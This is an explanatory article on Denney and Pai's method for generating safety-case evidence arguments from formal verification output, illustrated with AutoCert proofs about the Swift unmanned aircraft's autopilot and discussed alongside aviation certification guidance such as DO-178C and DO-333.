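# Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai on formal proofs as evidence in software certification

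## What problem did Denney and Pai set out to solve?

In *Evidence Arguments for Using Formal Methods in Software Certification* (2013), Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai proposed a way to include mathematical proofs about software in the case that a developer makes to a safety regulator. The case would set out the reasoning and assumptions behind a verification tool's result as an argument that a reviewer can inspect, rather than only citing the result. A program would generate this argument from the tool's output. The six-page paper appeared in the supplemental proceedings of the International Symposium on Software Reliability Engineering (ISSRE).

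Denney and Pai then worked at NASA's Ames Research Center in California for the contractor SGT. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) lists both at the same centre under another contractor, KBR, and *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) lists the same affiliation for Pai. Denney and Pai built their method into AdvoCATE, a NASA toolset for writing safety cases.

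### What certification asks of aircraft software

Before an airliner enters service, its manufacturer must satisfy a regulator that the aircraft poses no unacceptable risk. In the United States, the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies complete aircraft and engines but never software alone. According to John Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011), this is because many hazardous situations come from unexpected interactions among supposedly separate systems.

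The manufacturer works out how each function could fail, malfunction or act when it should not, and grades the consequences on a five-level scale from no effect to catastrophic. Failures with worse consequences must be rarer. The customary limit for a catastrophic failure condition is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Rushby reconstructs this figure from a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which adds up to about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has 10 systems, each with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, a rate of 10⁻⁹ for each condition means that about one such failure is expected over the life of the fleet.

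Engineers carry such numbers down through the design as far as the hardware, but do not assign them to software. Pai explains that the guidelines for software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and instead base the rigour of the development process on how severe the consequences of a failure could be. For airborne software the guideline is DO-178C, published in 2011 by RTCA, a US body that writes aviation standards. It sorts software into levels, from A (a failure could be catastrophic) down to E, and sets objectives according to level. Developers must, for instance, review the requirements, trace them to code and tests, and keep strict control of versions. Under the previous edition, DO-178B, Level A software had to meet all 66 objectives and Level D software only 28.

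The FAA accepts DO-178C as one means of compliance, but not the only one, in its advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). A developer who chooses it should satisfy every objective for the software's level. This is still the case. RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* lists DO-178C, the 2011 edition, as current, and an FAA status report (2026) links the circular's planned successor to a new document on commercial and open-source software.

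There is a conundrum in this, as Rushby points out. The regulator limits how often things may fail, yet the objectives for software all concern correctness, and a higher level just means more of them. Why should more evidence of correctness make failure rarer? Rushby, drawing on earlier work by Bev Littlewood and others, answers with the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never suffer a safety failure however long it runs. Perfect software does not fail, so

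P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(software fails, given that it is imperfect).

Aircraft certification in effect sets the last factor to 1, and all the work of meeting objectives goes into reducing the one before it. Rushby doubts that this work reduces it to 10⁻⁹. From recorded incidents, he guesses that recent software fails at a rate of perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. He credits whole-system testing with a factor of a thousand, which leaves roughly 10⁻⁴ for the Level A objectives to deliver. The figures are rough, and he admits to taking shortcuts. He had to supply the argument himself because DO-178B lists the objectives without the reasoning that would connect them to safety.

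### Meeting objectives and arguing a case

The committees that wrote the standard presumably argued about why each objective belonged there, but they generally did not record their reasons. This matters when someone wants to use a different method. Rushby's example is a Level A objective that requires tests to achieve modified condition/decision coverage. Developers derive the tests from the requirements but measure how thoroughly the tests exercise the branches of the code. The obvious purpose is thorough testing, but Rushby finds two others. Tests derived from requirements can cover the branches only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code, so the objective forces developers to write detailed requirements. It also exposes code that no requirement calls for. A developer who replaced these tests with another method, and showed only that it was as thorough, could lose both benefits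 without anyone noticing.

The alternative is to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. (When the concern is wider than safety, it is usually called an assurance case.) Each statement that needs support is called a claim, and is supported by further claims or by evidence. In *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development*, Denney and Pai give two motives for structuring the argument explicitly. It lets a reader trace a safety claim to its evidence, and it makes the argument easier to criticise. The evidence concerns the particular product, whereas a standard requires much the same activities for every product at the same level. By the time NASA published *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* in 2020, safety cases had become more common in industries including offshore oil and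 gas, defence, civil aviation and cars.

An explicit argument can still be bad. After a Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found its safety case worthless. The standards also have a good record. When Rushby wrote, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error, although he thinks the industry's experience and safety culture may be part of the reason. Denney and Pai regard safety cases as compatible with DO-178C and do not propose to scrap it.

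Denney and Pai draw their safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language currently defined by SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). Suppose an aircraft has a software function that pumps fuel between its tanks. The diagram starts with a goal, GSN's word for a claim: "The fuel transfer function is correct." Denney and Pai advise placing other nodes beside a correctness claim like this. A context node points to the function's specification, an assumption node records that the specification is valid, and a justification node explains why correctness matters to safety (badly distributed fuel can unbalance the aircraft or starve an engine).

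Below the goal, a strategy node shows how it is broken up, in this case "argue over each requirement in the specification". Under the strategy are two narrower goals: the function never runs a pump on an empty tank, and it keeps the left and right tanks within 200 kilograms of each other. Each goal ends in a solution node that points to evidence, a test report for the first and a proof for the second. A reviewer can follow the lines up from the proof to see what it supports, or work down from the top to find claims that lack support.

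### Where proofs and tools come in

The proof in that last node would come from a formal method, a mathematically based technique for establishing that software, or a model of it, has a stated property. One might want a proof in a safety case because, given its assumptions, it covers all of a program's possible inputs, while a test tries only some of them. Regulators were slow to accommodate proofs, partly because much of DO-178B referred explicitly to tests. Airbus got credit for formal methods on the A380, but Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, reports that persuading the authorities was apparently not trivial.

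RTCA published two relevant companion documents with DO-178C. Under DO-333, a developer may replace some testing with formal analysis if the method is sound (it never declares a property true when it may be false) and anything true of the formal model is also true of the real software. DO-330 provides objectives for tool qualification, the process of showing a certifier that a software tool is reliable enough for its stated use.

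### Can one trust the result, and does it fit?

Suppose the developer now runs a formal tool on the fuel transfer function and the tool reports success. Denney and Pai ask why anyone should trust that report and, if it is trustworthy, whether it suits the claim it is meant to support.

Whether a proof can be trusted and whether it bears on safety are separate questions. Suppose a tool reports a proof that the tank feeding the engines never runs dry while fuel remains elsewhere. That property is directly relevant to the safety analysis, but the proof is worthless if the tool has a bug or someone gave it a false axiom. Now suppose a flawless tool proves that the program never reads past the end of its table of tank levels. This result is useful, since such errors can crash a program, but it doesn't show that the engines get their fuel. The program could read its table correctly and still pump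 fuel the wrong way, and improving the prover would not help.

Fit arguably deserves at least as much attention as trust. Rushby interprets incident reports, supported by anecdotes, as showing that essentially all flight software failures come from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. The sample is small, because companies do not publish their internal data and only failures that provoke an incident become known. It may also understate how often programmers make mistakes, since the DO-178B process seems to be good at removing coding errors before an aircraft flies. Even so, the pattern should worry anyone who relies on proofs of correctness. Such a proof compares the code with a requirement, so if the requirement is wrong, code that does the wrong thing can still be proved correct. In the GSN example, the developer covers this risk only with an assumption node stating that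 the specification is valid.

DO-330 addresses trust in the tools, and DO-333 addresses the proper use of formal results. Like DO-178C, both set objectives for the developer to satisfy. Denney and Pai observe that this repeats, for tools, the weakness that safety cases are meant to fix. A developer can show that a tool has met its qualification objectives, but the connection to the aircraft's safety stays implicit. They conclude that the reasons for wanting product-specific evidence and argument about software apply equally to the tools that check it.

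This seems right, at least for the question of fit. Knowing that a tool's makers followed a sound process gives a reviewer some information about the tool in general, but not about which property it proved for a particular piece of code or what it assumed in the proof. The observation is harder to apply to the question of trust, because a full answer would include an argument about the tool itself, which Denney and Pai leave to future work.

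### Proofs as black boxes

Denney and Pai also observe that developers had included the output of formal tools in safety cases "largely as black-box evidence", by which they mean that the safety case usually refers only to the result. In the fuel example, the safety case would have a single solution node reading "proof of tank balance", with a file name. They offer no survey to support "largely", though they do point to another method that integrates formal evidence by reference in this way.

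Somebody had to translate into logic the requirement that the two sides stay within 200 kilograms of each other, and the reviewer cannot see that translation. Nor can the reviewer see which axioms the proof started from, or whether the tool completed the proof automatically or left some steps for a person to inspect. Suppose the proof assumes that the fuel gauges read accurately, which is reasonable when proving something about the pumping logic. If the hazard that led to the requirement was a stuck gauge, the proof does not address it, and the reviewer cannot tell this from the diagram.

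Denney and Pai call this an assurance deficit, a gap in knowledge that limits confidence in a claim or in its evidence. They take the term from *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, in which Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues recommend adding a separate "confidence argument" to document how much confidence the safety argument deserves. Guidance from the University of York describes several responses to a deficit: change the design or the requirements, restrict how people operate the system, produce more information to fill the gap, or accept the risk.

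An evidence argument can fill the gap. Under the claim about tank balance, the reviewer would find the formal version of the claim, the assumptions, the steps the tool divided the problem into, and, at the bottom, the individual proofs. Denney had worked with Nurlida Basir and Bernd Fischer on turning proofs into safety arguments since 2008. In the 2013 paper, Denney and Pai aim for a general method and demonstrate it with AutoCert, a NASA code analysis tool, on the autopilot of the Swift, an unmanned aircraft.

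Denney and Pai describe the result as a transformation of information that the verification already contains, which limits the deficits it can remove. If the tool recorded its assumption that the gauges are accurate, the reviewer can now see that assumption and object to it. But the tool's output contains no trace of an unknown bug in the prover, so the evidence argument will present a faulty proof the same way it presents a good one.

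## How is a formal proof turned into an evidence argument?

Denney and Pai's method has five steps. An engineer restates an informal claim in a tool's formal language, runs the tool, and maps the output to a table. An algorithm uses the table to fill in an argument template, and AdvoCATE attaches the finished argument to the safety case below the original claim. In their example, the Swift's autopilot computes, among other things, a command for the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings that roll the aircraft.

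Denney, Pai and Pohl (2011), in *Automating the Generation of Heterogeneous Aviation Safety Cases*, analysed the hazards, wrote the formal claim and reported the proofs for this example. They used scripts specific to AutoCert to turn its output into an argument. In the 2013 paper, Denney and Pai generalised this into an architecture meant to work with other tools, although each tool needs its own templates to represent its reasoning. They applied the AutoCert templates to the aileron claim but did not repeat the proof counts.

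### From a hazard to a formal claim

Denney and colleagues list failure of the autopilot module among the hazards of the Swift's descent. A faulty autopilot could send wrong signals to the control surfaces, and the aircraft could go out of control. They therefore require the autopilot to execute safe manoeuvres for all commands. To do this, it must, among other things, correctly compute its outputs to the actuators that move those surfaces, including the aileron control variable.

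They wrote the upper part of the safety case by hand. With some intermediate claims left out, it runs as follows:

1. The Swift is safe at a given site, in given weather, for a given mission and configuration.
2. Measures are in place against avionics failures during descent.
3. Measures are in place against software failures during descent.
4. The autopilot module is correct.
5. The implementation of its controller module is correct.
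6. The implementation of the controller for the aileron control variable is correct.

Halfway down, the argument moves from hazards to correctness. Denney and colleagues justify this in a context node, where they state that incorrect behaviour is unsafe for this software. They also leave a goal open under the autopilot claim, because someone still has to show that the autopilot meets the requirements on the aircraft as a whole.

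AutoCert cannot process the English sentence at the bottom, so an engineer translates it:

`has_unit(output->m_aileron_m1p1, desired(aileron))`

The first term is the program variable that holds the aileron command. A "unit" here is the kind of quantity a value represents, not a measure such as degrees or metres. The formula means that the variable holds the desired aileron setting rather than, for instance, the current roll angle.

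The proofs start from a domain theory, which consists of axioms and function specifications. In this theory, a value counts as a desired aileron setting if a particular controller function computed it from a roll error. Proving the code correct can therefore establish that it feeds the right quantities into the right functions, but not that the controller is well tuned, because the formula doesn't cover how the aircraft responds.

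Denney and Pai sketched a template for this translation in 2013 and gave it in full in *Safety Case Patterns* (2015). The template puts the informal claim at the top and the formal claim below it. Between them, a strategy node names the formal language and the domain theory, and an assumption node lists whatever the engineer assumed in translating. The engineer can also add claims that the program variable properly represents the physical quantity and that the formula properly captures the informal property. An engineer who leaves these out is assuming that the translation is valid. In AdvoCATE, the user either types in the formula or takes it from AutoCert's input file.

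### AutoCert's two phases

In its first phase, AutoCert works out what must be true at various points in the code for the claim to hold. It uses annotation schemas, which match a piece of code to a statement about its inputs and result. The schema for the aileron calculation matches line 542 of the autopilot code to the statement that the output is a desired aileron setting if the input is a roll error. AutoCert then has to establish that the input is a roll error, so it moves on to the code that computes that input.

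The same pattern continues through the whole calculation. The roll error is the difference between the current and desired roll. The desired roll comes from the heading error, and the desired heading depends on how far the aircraft has strayed from the line between two waypoints. AutoCert infers invariants about these variables, which are statements that hold whenever the program reaches the relevant point.

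From the invariants, AutoCert generates verification conditions. These are logical formulas which, if all of them are proved, show that the code has the property, given the assumptions. Most of them ask whether a value keeps its meaning when the code adjusts it. If a roll error falls below −π radians, for example, the code adds a full turn. To show that the result is still a roll error, a prover can use this axiom from the domain theory:

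has_unit(E, error(roll)) and E < −π ⇒ has_unit(E + 2π, error(roll)).

In the second phase, AutoCert passes the verification conditions to automated theorem provers. The aileron claim produced 51 conditions, and a parallel claim about the elevator, which controls pitch, produced 13. Denney and colleagues report in the 2011 work that a suite of five provers proved all 64. The proofs do not cover two of the 44 lines of calculation behind the aileron requirement or two of the seven behind the elevator requirement, because those lines had no schema.

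AutoCert also writes a file that lists the invariants, how they depend on one another, the verification conditions and the axioms used, with links to the proofs. Denney and Pai build the evidence argument from this file, most of which goes unused in a safety case that treats the proof as a black box.

### Filling in the argument pattern

An argument pattern is a reusable template for a safety argument, with parameters to fill in. Denney and Pai think formal verification generally works by divide and conquer, and they use patterns to record how a particular tool divides a problem and solves the pieces.

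Denney and Pai's main pattern for AutoCert starts with a claim that a formal property holds at a given location, such as a line of code. If AutoCert can decompose the property, two kinds of claim may appear below. The first is that a verification condition holds. Under this claim, the pattern includes the theorem prover's name and a claim that a proof exists, and it ends in a solution node that points to the proof. The second is that a further property holds, such as the input being a roll error. This claim has the same form as the one at the top, so an arrow loops back and the pattern repeats. AutoCert's output determines the number of repetitions.

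When AutoCert fails to decompose a property or produce a verification condition, the pattern offers human inspection instead. The finished argument may therefore mix proofs with human judgement, and a reviewer can see which claims depend on each. The generated 2011 argument already included human inspection. AutoCert assumed that library functions meet their specifications, and the argument cited a report in which someone had inspected one of these functions.

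(A second pattern breaks a requirement up over the components of the software, whose structure AutoCert recovers from the code. The aileron claim did not need it.)

Filling in a pattern requires a pattern data table. Its columns correspond to the pattern's parameters, and each row supplies values for a pass through the pattern. With the 2011 data, the first row might contain the aileron property, the two verification conditions that arise at line 542, and the roll-error property. The next row would contain whatever the roll error depends on. It also needs a label, called a join point, to show that the new branch belongs under the roll-error claim.

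The algorithm goes through the table row by row. It creates a node for each value, copies in the pattern's fixed text, and connects the new branch at its join point. Automation is attractive because these arguments get large. The 2011 safety case covered only part of the Swift but had 220 claims, and the earlier scripts had generated about 150 of them.

### What the algorithm guarantees

Denney and Pai, in *A Formal Basis for Safety Case Patterns*, define patterns mathematically and give the algorithm. Let P be a pattern and τ a data table. ⟦P⟧ is the set of all arguments that one can obtain from P by filling in its parameters, choosing among its alternatives, copying its repeatable parts a permitted number of times and unrolling its loops. In its 2015 version, the theorem is that

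instantiate(P, τ) ∈ ⟦P⟧,

provided that τ complies with P and is complete, and that P meets three conditions. Every loop must have a way out, the data must settle how often each repeatable part appears, and no node in the finished argument may have two parents. If the data are incomplete, the algorithm still produces a well-formed upper part of such an argument.

Denney and Pai first published the result in 2013, without a proof and without separating complete from incomplete data. In their 2015 memorandum, they added this distinction and the condition about parents, and sketched a proof using a representative case. They had not yet defined algorithms to check a pattern for inescapable loops or badly specified repetitions, so the user had to make sure that the theorem applied.

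The theorem concerns only the argument's form. For example, the finished argument contains no loops or unresolved choices, and no goal leads to another without a strategy between them. The argument can still be false. If someone entered the name of a nonexistent proof file in the table, the algorithm would put it in a solution node, and the theorem would still hold. Likewise, a pattern with a gap in its reasoning would produce a well-formed argument with the same gap.

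The guarantee is still useful to reviewers. Once they have examined the reasoning in a pattern, they do not need to check every argument generated from it for new structural mistakes, and can concentrate on the data.

### Attaching the argument and mapping it to DO-333

In the 2013 diagrams, the informal aileron claim is goal G7 and its formal version is goal G53. The user runs AutoCert from G53, and AdvoCATE attaches the evidence argument to that node. The published diagram shows only one step of the decomposition in readable form and the rest in a bird's-eye view. AdvoCATE can hide proof details that a reader does not need.

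Denney and Pai relate this structure to objectives in DO-333, the guidance on formal methods that accompanies DO-178C. Two objectives concern whether verification covers the high-level and low-level requirements. For these, a developer can point to the links from each formalised requirement down to its proofs. Another objective is that source code is traceable to low-level requirements. Context nodes in the evidence argument cite the relevant code, and a reader can follow the links from these nodes up through G53 to G7.

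Denney and Pai say that many other objectives can be mapped in the same way, but they do not list them. The objectives they do list all concern tracing one item to another, which a generated diagram should show well. A developer would still have to justify separately that the formal method is sound.

### Other ways to connect proofs and safety cases

The confidence arguments of Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues also address assurance deficits. In a confidence argument for the aileron claim, the developer might identify a possible bug in a theorem prover as a source of doubt and explain why they consider the risk acceptable. The evidence argument would instead show which verification condition the prover proved and how it supports the claim. Denney and Pai regard the two as complementary, which is hard to dispute because each argument contains information the other lacks.

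The Evidential Tool Bus is a framework for producing and maintaining claims using several tools. Denney and Pai distinguish it from their own work by its focus on the workflow that connects the tools, which may be distributed. It addresses the practical problem of coordinating many analyses and keeping their results up to date, which does not arise in a single AutoCert run. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) cites a later project that used the framework to coordinate testing and simulation tools while maintaining an assurance case step by step.

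Isabelle/SACM goes further in formalising the safety case itself. SACM is a standard data model for assurance cases, and Isabelle is a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking proofs. Embedding the model in Isabelle lets a computer check an assurance case for logical consistency and lets the author link Isabelle proofs to it directly as evidence. Yan and colleagues note that Isabelle/SACM offers limited automation.

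Patrick Graydon surveyed the literature in *Formal Assurance Arguments: A Solution in Search of a Problem?* (2015) and thought it unclear whether formalising assurance arguments improves them, or whether any improvement outweighs the drawbacks. One possible drawback is that fewer people can review the argument, because fewer people can read formal logic.

This worry applies less to Denney and Pai than to an approach that puts the whole argument into logic. They formalise which nodes may connect to which, and most of the text in the nodes can remain English. The diagram also keeps the informal version of the aileron claim, so an aviation expert can question it without knowing AutoCert's language. Below G53, however, the reader does need some logic, and most of the claims in the 2011 example were in the generated part. Denney and colleagues produced a draft prose version of the argument, which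 may help. They also proposed a way to measure how understandable a safety case is, but reported no scores from readers.

Someone has to write a pattern only once for each tool and can then reuse it, which seems less work than formalising every argument separately. Denney and Pai concede that the mathematical foundations may not be directly useful to practitioners, but they hope the foundations will make the field more credible. They have no experiment showing that reviewers find more mistakes with an evidence argument than with a plain reference to a proof, so Graydon's question remains open for their method too.

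### What people still do by hand

AdvoCATE's integration with AutoCert was hard-coded in 2013. To add another tool, someone would have to describe its reasoning as patterns, map its output to the patterns' parameters, and specify its input format and how to run it. Denney and Pai had a preliminary interface for IKOS, a tool that uses a different formal method.

The user also still had to translate claims into logic. Yan and colleagues try to make this easier with templates in restricted English. In one of their examples, a robot searches for dangerous gases and must drop a flag when it finds one. In the template, the requirement becomes "When sys::stop.in occurs, sys::flag.out shall also be seen", and software turns this into a formula for a verification tool. The engineer does not need to know the tool's language, but must know that the event called "stop" represents the detection of a dangerous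 gas.

Yan and colleagues also want to keep the evidence current. In earlier approaches, which they say include Denney and Pai's, a change to the system does not automatically trigger new verification. If a programmer edited line 542 of the Swift's autopilot, the safety case could still cite proofs about the old code until someone ran AutoCert again. In their 2026 workflow, software can repeat the model checking and update the assurance case if the requirements have not changed.

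The time savings are less clear-cut. By their estimate, an engineer needs 5 to 10 minutes to put a requirement into a template. This replaces 3 to 10 minutes of writing the formula by hand and another minute or two of updating the evidence. For someone fluent in the formal languages, the first pass may therefore save nothing. The benefit should come when the system changes and the same requirements need checking again, since the conversion steps took less than a second in total even in the largest of their four case studies. (This excludes the verification itself, which takes up most of the running time.)

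Yan and colleagues' approach also requires some manual work. Engineers must add theorem-proving results to the assurance case themselves, and when a check fails, they have to inspect the counterexample outside the automated workflow. The case studies were small, with only a few properties each. AutoCert analyses source code, whereas Yan and colleagues verify models of a robot's software, so their proofs can be up to date with the model without showing that the code follows it.

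## What do the proof and the tool still ask a certifier to trust?

Even when a prover has proved every verification condition, the aileron claim depends on statements that AutoCert accepted without proof. An evidence argument can include these statements for review, but someone still has to decide whether to believe them.

### Assumptions about the inputs

Denney and colleagues list 20 external assumptions for the aileron claim. Eighteen give the meaning of a variable, for example that it holds the aircraft's current roll or a position in north and east coordinates. The other two restrict the proof to one combination of autopilot modes, in which the aircraft follows the line between two waypoints and holds a commanded altitude. The proof does not cover the "no flyback" version of line-following or the mode for pitch commands, both of which also appear in the axioms.

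If the module that reads the sensors stored the aircraft's pitch in the variable meant for its roll, AutoCert would still treat that variable as the roll, and the proof would succeed. A certifier therefore needs separate evidence about the sensor module, such as a test.

Some of the 20 assumptions may be unnecessary. According to the same draft, the aileron command depends on five input variables (the heading, the roll and three positions), so the assumptions about pitch, altitude and airspeed seem irrelevant to it. In *Safety Cases for the Formal Verification of Automatically Generated Code*, a doctoral thesis that builds on AutoCert, Basir (2010) designed arguments that use only the minimum set of external assumptions, so reviewers would not have to justify the rest.

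AutoCert takes the specifications of library functions on trust, and these can be weak. For example, one function calculates the heading from one waypoint to another, but its formal specification requires only that, given two positions, the result is an initial heading. A call with the waypoints in the wrong order would still satisfy it.

### A heading and its reverse

The axioms have a similar weakness. Denney and colleagues stress that their domain theory is preliminary and that they have not yet validated it. Two of its axioms define the initial heading. Let PE and PN be the east and north coordinates of the previous waypoint, and WE and WN those of the current one. Provided that these are indeed east and north positions, the axioms are:

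H = atan2(PE − WE, PN − WN) ⇒ has_unit(H, initial(heading))

H = atan2(WE − PE, WN − PN) ⇒ has_unit(H, initial(heading))

The function atan2 turns an east distance and a north distance into a direction, measured as an angle clockwise from north. Both axioms apply to any pair of waypoints, so it doesn't matter which waypoint is called P. Swapping the letters in the first axiom gives the second, so they are the same axiom.

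If the current waypoint lies 1,000 feet due east of the previous one, the first formula gives atan2(−1000, 0) = −π/2, which is west, and the second gives atan2(1000, 0) = π/2, which is east. Both are initial headings under the axioms.

Comments beside the axioms refer to geometric conditions that decide the order of the arguments, but the formulas omit them. With the axioms as printed, a proof that relied on them would still succeed if the code chose the wrong order, and the autopilot could then steer away from its waypoint. Denney and colleagues do not report such an error in the Swift's code, which may well choose the right order every time.

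The axioms for the bank limit are similarly loose. According to the comments, the limit replaces the desired roll when the desired roll would exceed it. But the formulas make the limit, in either direction, a desired roll in all circumstances. A prover could therefore accept code that always set the desired roll to the steepest permitted bank (40 degrees by default) to one side.

These proofs can still catch a programmer who confuses a roll with a heading. But most readers of the informal claim would expect a correct controller to turn the right way. The evidence argument refers to the domain theory, but a reviewer would have to read the axioms to notice the problem.

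Denney and Pai describe increasing levels of scrutiny for axioms. One can assume that they are valid, inspect them, or test them against an executable model, which people can also inspect. A test with the two waypoints above should expose the error in the heading axioms, as long as the model distinguishes east from west. Such checks deserve priority if Basir is right that errors in the domain theory and invalid assumptions are the most likely sources of invalid proofs.

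### What the coverage figures measure

Denney and colleagues measured the coverage of their safety case in several ways, with results from 14 to 92 per cent.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 2 of 14 (14%) | Component-failure hazards for which the safety case contains developed claims |
| 151 of 204 (74%) | Claims about hazards that lead down to evidence or a verification condition |
| 152 of 220 (69%) | Claims that software generated automatically |
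| 47 of 51 (92%) | Lines of code behind the aileron and elevator requirements that AutoCert processed |

The safety case addresses only two hazards, avionics failure and actuation failure, because Denney and colleagues wanted to demonstrate one complete path from a hazard to the code. They recommend reporting the number of hazards addressed alongside the share of claims with support. The number of hazards matters because the share of supported claims depends on how finely a tool divides up a problem. If AutoCert had generated another 100 supported claims about the aileron, the share would have risen from 74 to 83 per cent, but 12 hazards would still have had no argument.

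The share of generated claims is mainly a measure of saved labour. (The counts are not fully consistent, as another table puts the number of generated claims at 154.)

The 92 per cent figure is the easiest to misread. Denney and colleagues call 47 of the 51 lines "verified", meaning that AutoCert processed them to generate verification conditions. The 51 lines exclude all autopilot code that does not contribute to the two requirements. A processed line can also be wrong in a way that the property doesn't capture, as with the reversed heading.

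### Putting a number on confidence

Denney and colleagues also tried to measure how much confidence a safety argument deserves. They used a different claim, that the autopilot correctly calculates the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). The evidence for it was a wind-tunnel calibration of the air-data probe, the probe's data sheet, an expert review of the formula, and a proof that the code implements the formula.

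Denney and colleagues represent each source of doubt as a variable between 0 and 1 in a Bayesian network, a model for calculating how uncertainties combine. They describe confidence in the proof with a bell curve that has a mean of 0.9 and is cut off at 0 and 1. They base this mainly on the judgement of the people who developed the verification tools. Developers know their tools well, but a certifier may want the opinion of someone with less stake in them. They leave modelling what could go wrong inside the tools to future work.

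The next step is to combine confidence in the proof, Cp, with confidence in the specification, Cs. In the network, confidence that the computation is correct centres on their average:

(Cp + Cs) / 2.

If the proof is perfect but the specification is certainly wrong, then Cp = 1 and Cs = 0, and their average is 0.5, which counts as "medium" confidence in the network. But the proof shows only that the code implements a wrong formula, so confidence in the computation should be close to zero.

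Averaging also gives too high a figure in less extreme cases. If the proof and the specification each had a 90 per cent chance of being right, independently of each other, the chance that both were right would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, whereas the average is 0.9.

Denney and colleagues call the investigation preliminary and acknowledge that the weights need more justification. But different weights would not solve the problem, because a perfect proof with any weight above zero would still add some credit to a wrong computation. The problem comes from averaging the two values, not from using a Bayesian network, which could just as well use their product or the lower of the two.

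### Possible perfection

In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, Rushby (2009) offers a better way to combine these doubts. He applies Littlewood's idea of possibly perfect software to formal verification, and so multiplies the probability that the software is imperfect by the probability that it will fail if it is imperfect.

Suppose an assessor thinks the software has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect, and that if it is imperfect, it would fail on 1 in 100 demands. The probability of failure on a demand is then 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶.

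Perfection here includes having the right requirements. If the specification for the angle of attack is certainly wrong in a way that can cause a failure, the probability of imperfection is 1, however good the proof is. This calculation therefore avoids the averaging model's mistake.

The assessor still has to estimate the probability of imperfection, and Rushby lists what could undermine a proof:

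- Someone has misunderstood the requirements or the assumptions.
- Someone has translated them into logic badly. The axioms may contradict each other, in which case a prover can prove anything, or they may be consistent but wrong.
- The verification has gaps, for instance between the analysed program and the code that finally runs.
- The verification tool is unsound and proves something false.

Rushby leaves misunderstood requirements out of his estimate, although he considers them the main source of failure. He expects developers to use verified software mainly for small monitors and backups, whose requirements come directly from the safety case. An error there would call the whole system into question, not just the proof. This exclusion seems hard to defend for the Swift, where the verified code calculates the commands that steer the aircraft.

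Of the remaining hazards, Rushby worries most about bad formalisation, then about gaps, and much less about unsound tools. The heading axioms illustrate his main worry. He recommends challenging a formalisation by trying to prove things that ought to follow from it and things that ought not to. For example, an engineer could use a prover to try to prove that the reverse of every initial heading is also an initial heading. If the proof succeeded, the engineer would know that the axioms needed work.

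AutoCert's proofs also have gaps of the kind Rushby describes. Basir, Denney and Fischer explain in *Building Heterogeneous Safety Cases for Automatically Generated Code* that the proofs establish only partial correctness, meaning that if the program finishes, its result has the required property. They do not show that it finishes, or that it does so in time, so an autopilot that calculated the right aileron setting a second too late could satisfy the proof. The proofs also treat computer arithmetic as exact.

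### How small could the doubt become?

Rushby gives the example of a system in which a complex channel does the work and a simpler, verified channel steps in when something goes wrong. His work with Littlewood shows that the system's probability of failure is at most the probability that the first channel fails multiplied by the probability that the second is imperfect. If both are 10⁻⁴, the system fails with a probability of at most 10⁻⁸. One cannot just multiply the two channels' failure rates, because the same difficult situation may make both fail.

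The nuclear power station at Darlington in Ontario has a similar division. Bender, Maibaum and colleagues (2011), in *Positioning Verification in the Context of Software/System Certification*, report that its developers fully verified the shutdown system's tens of thousands of lines of code. The control system, with about half a million lines, was separate and much less critical. This separation made the verification feasible with the technology of the early 1990s, but the proof was still only part of the safety case.

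For the verified channel in his example, Rushby suggests allowing about 10⁻⁵ for an unsound tool and dividing most of the 10⁻⁴ budget between bad formalisation and gaps. He later suggests that careful work could justify around 10⁻⁴ for each of the latter two. The three figures add up to 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, about twice the budget, although he gives only orders of magnitude.

An assessor would probably find it harder to defend any of these numbers. Rushby ranks the hazards from personal experience, which may be enough for a ranking but can hardly establish a rate of 1 in 10,000. He wants assessors to try the method on real systems and find its difficulties.

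The faults Rushby mentions support his ranking. When researchers used tools to analyse several specifications in the Z notation, some of them industrially significant, they found flaws in most. Other people found flaws in some of Rushby's own specifications, though none that invalidated his theorems. All the major verification systems had also contained flaws, but he knew of no false result that had escaped into wider use. This is reassuring about the provers of 2009, though there may be false results that nobody has discovered.

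### The missing argument about the tool

Denney and Pai concede at the end of their 2013 paper that their approach "has not yet addressed the argument about the tool itself". Denney had planned such an argument with Basir and Fischer in *Deriving Safety Cases for the Formal Safety Certification of Automatically Generated Code* (2009), which proposed two safety cases that would work together. One would use proofs about a program to argue that it was safe. The other would examine the logic, the theorem prover and the other parts of the certification system to argue that the proofs deserved trust.

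They intended to reduce trust in complicated components to trust in simpler ones. A theorem prover may search through a vast number of possible steps, but a much smaller program can check the proof it finds. Rushby mentions the core of the HOL Light prover, which has about 400 lines of code and which a stronger version of the same prover has proved sound. (By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sound prover of this kind cannot prove its own soundness.)

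Basir and colleagues recognise that proof checking would not be enough for AutoCert. If AutoCert generated the wrong verification condition for line 542 of the autopilot, the prover could still find a valid proof of it, and the checker would rightly accept that proof, but it would not support the claim about the aileron. The second safety case would therefore also need to cover how AutoCert generates the conditions.

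They did not complete it in later work. Basir's thesis included claims that the certification system formalises safety adequately, that its logic is sound, and that it generates the right verification conditions. She left the arguments for all three to future work and listed the correctness of the generator and the provers among her assumptions.

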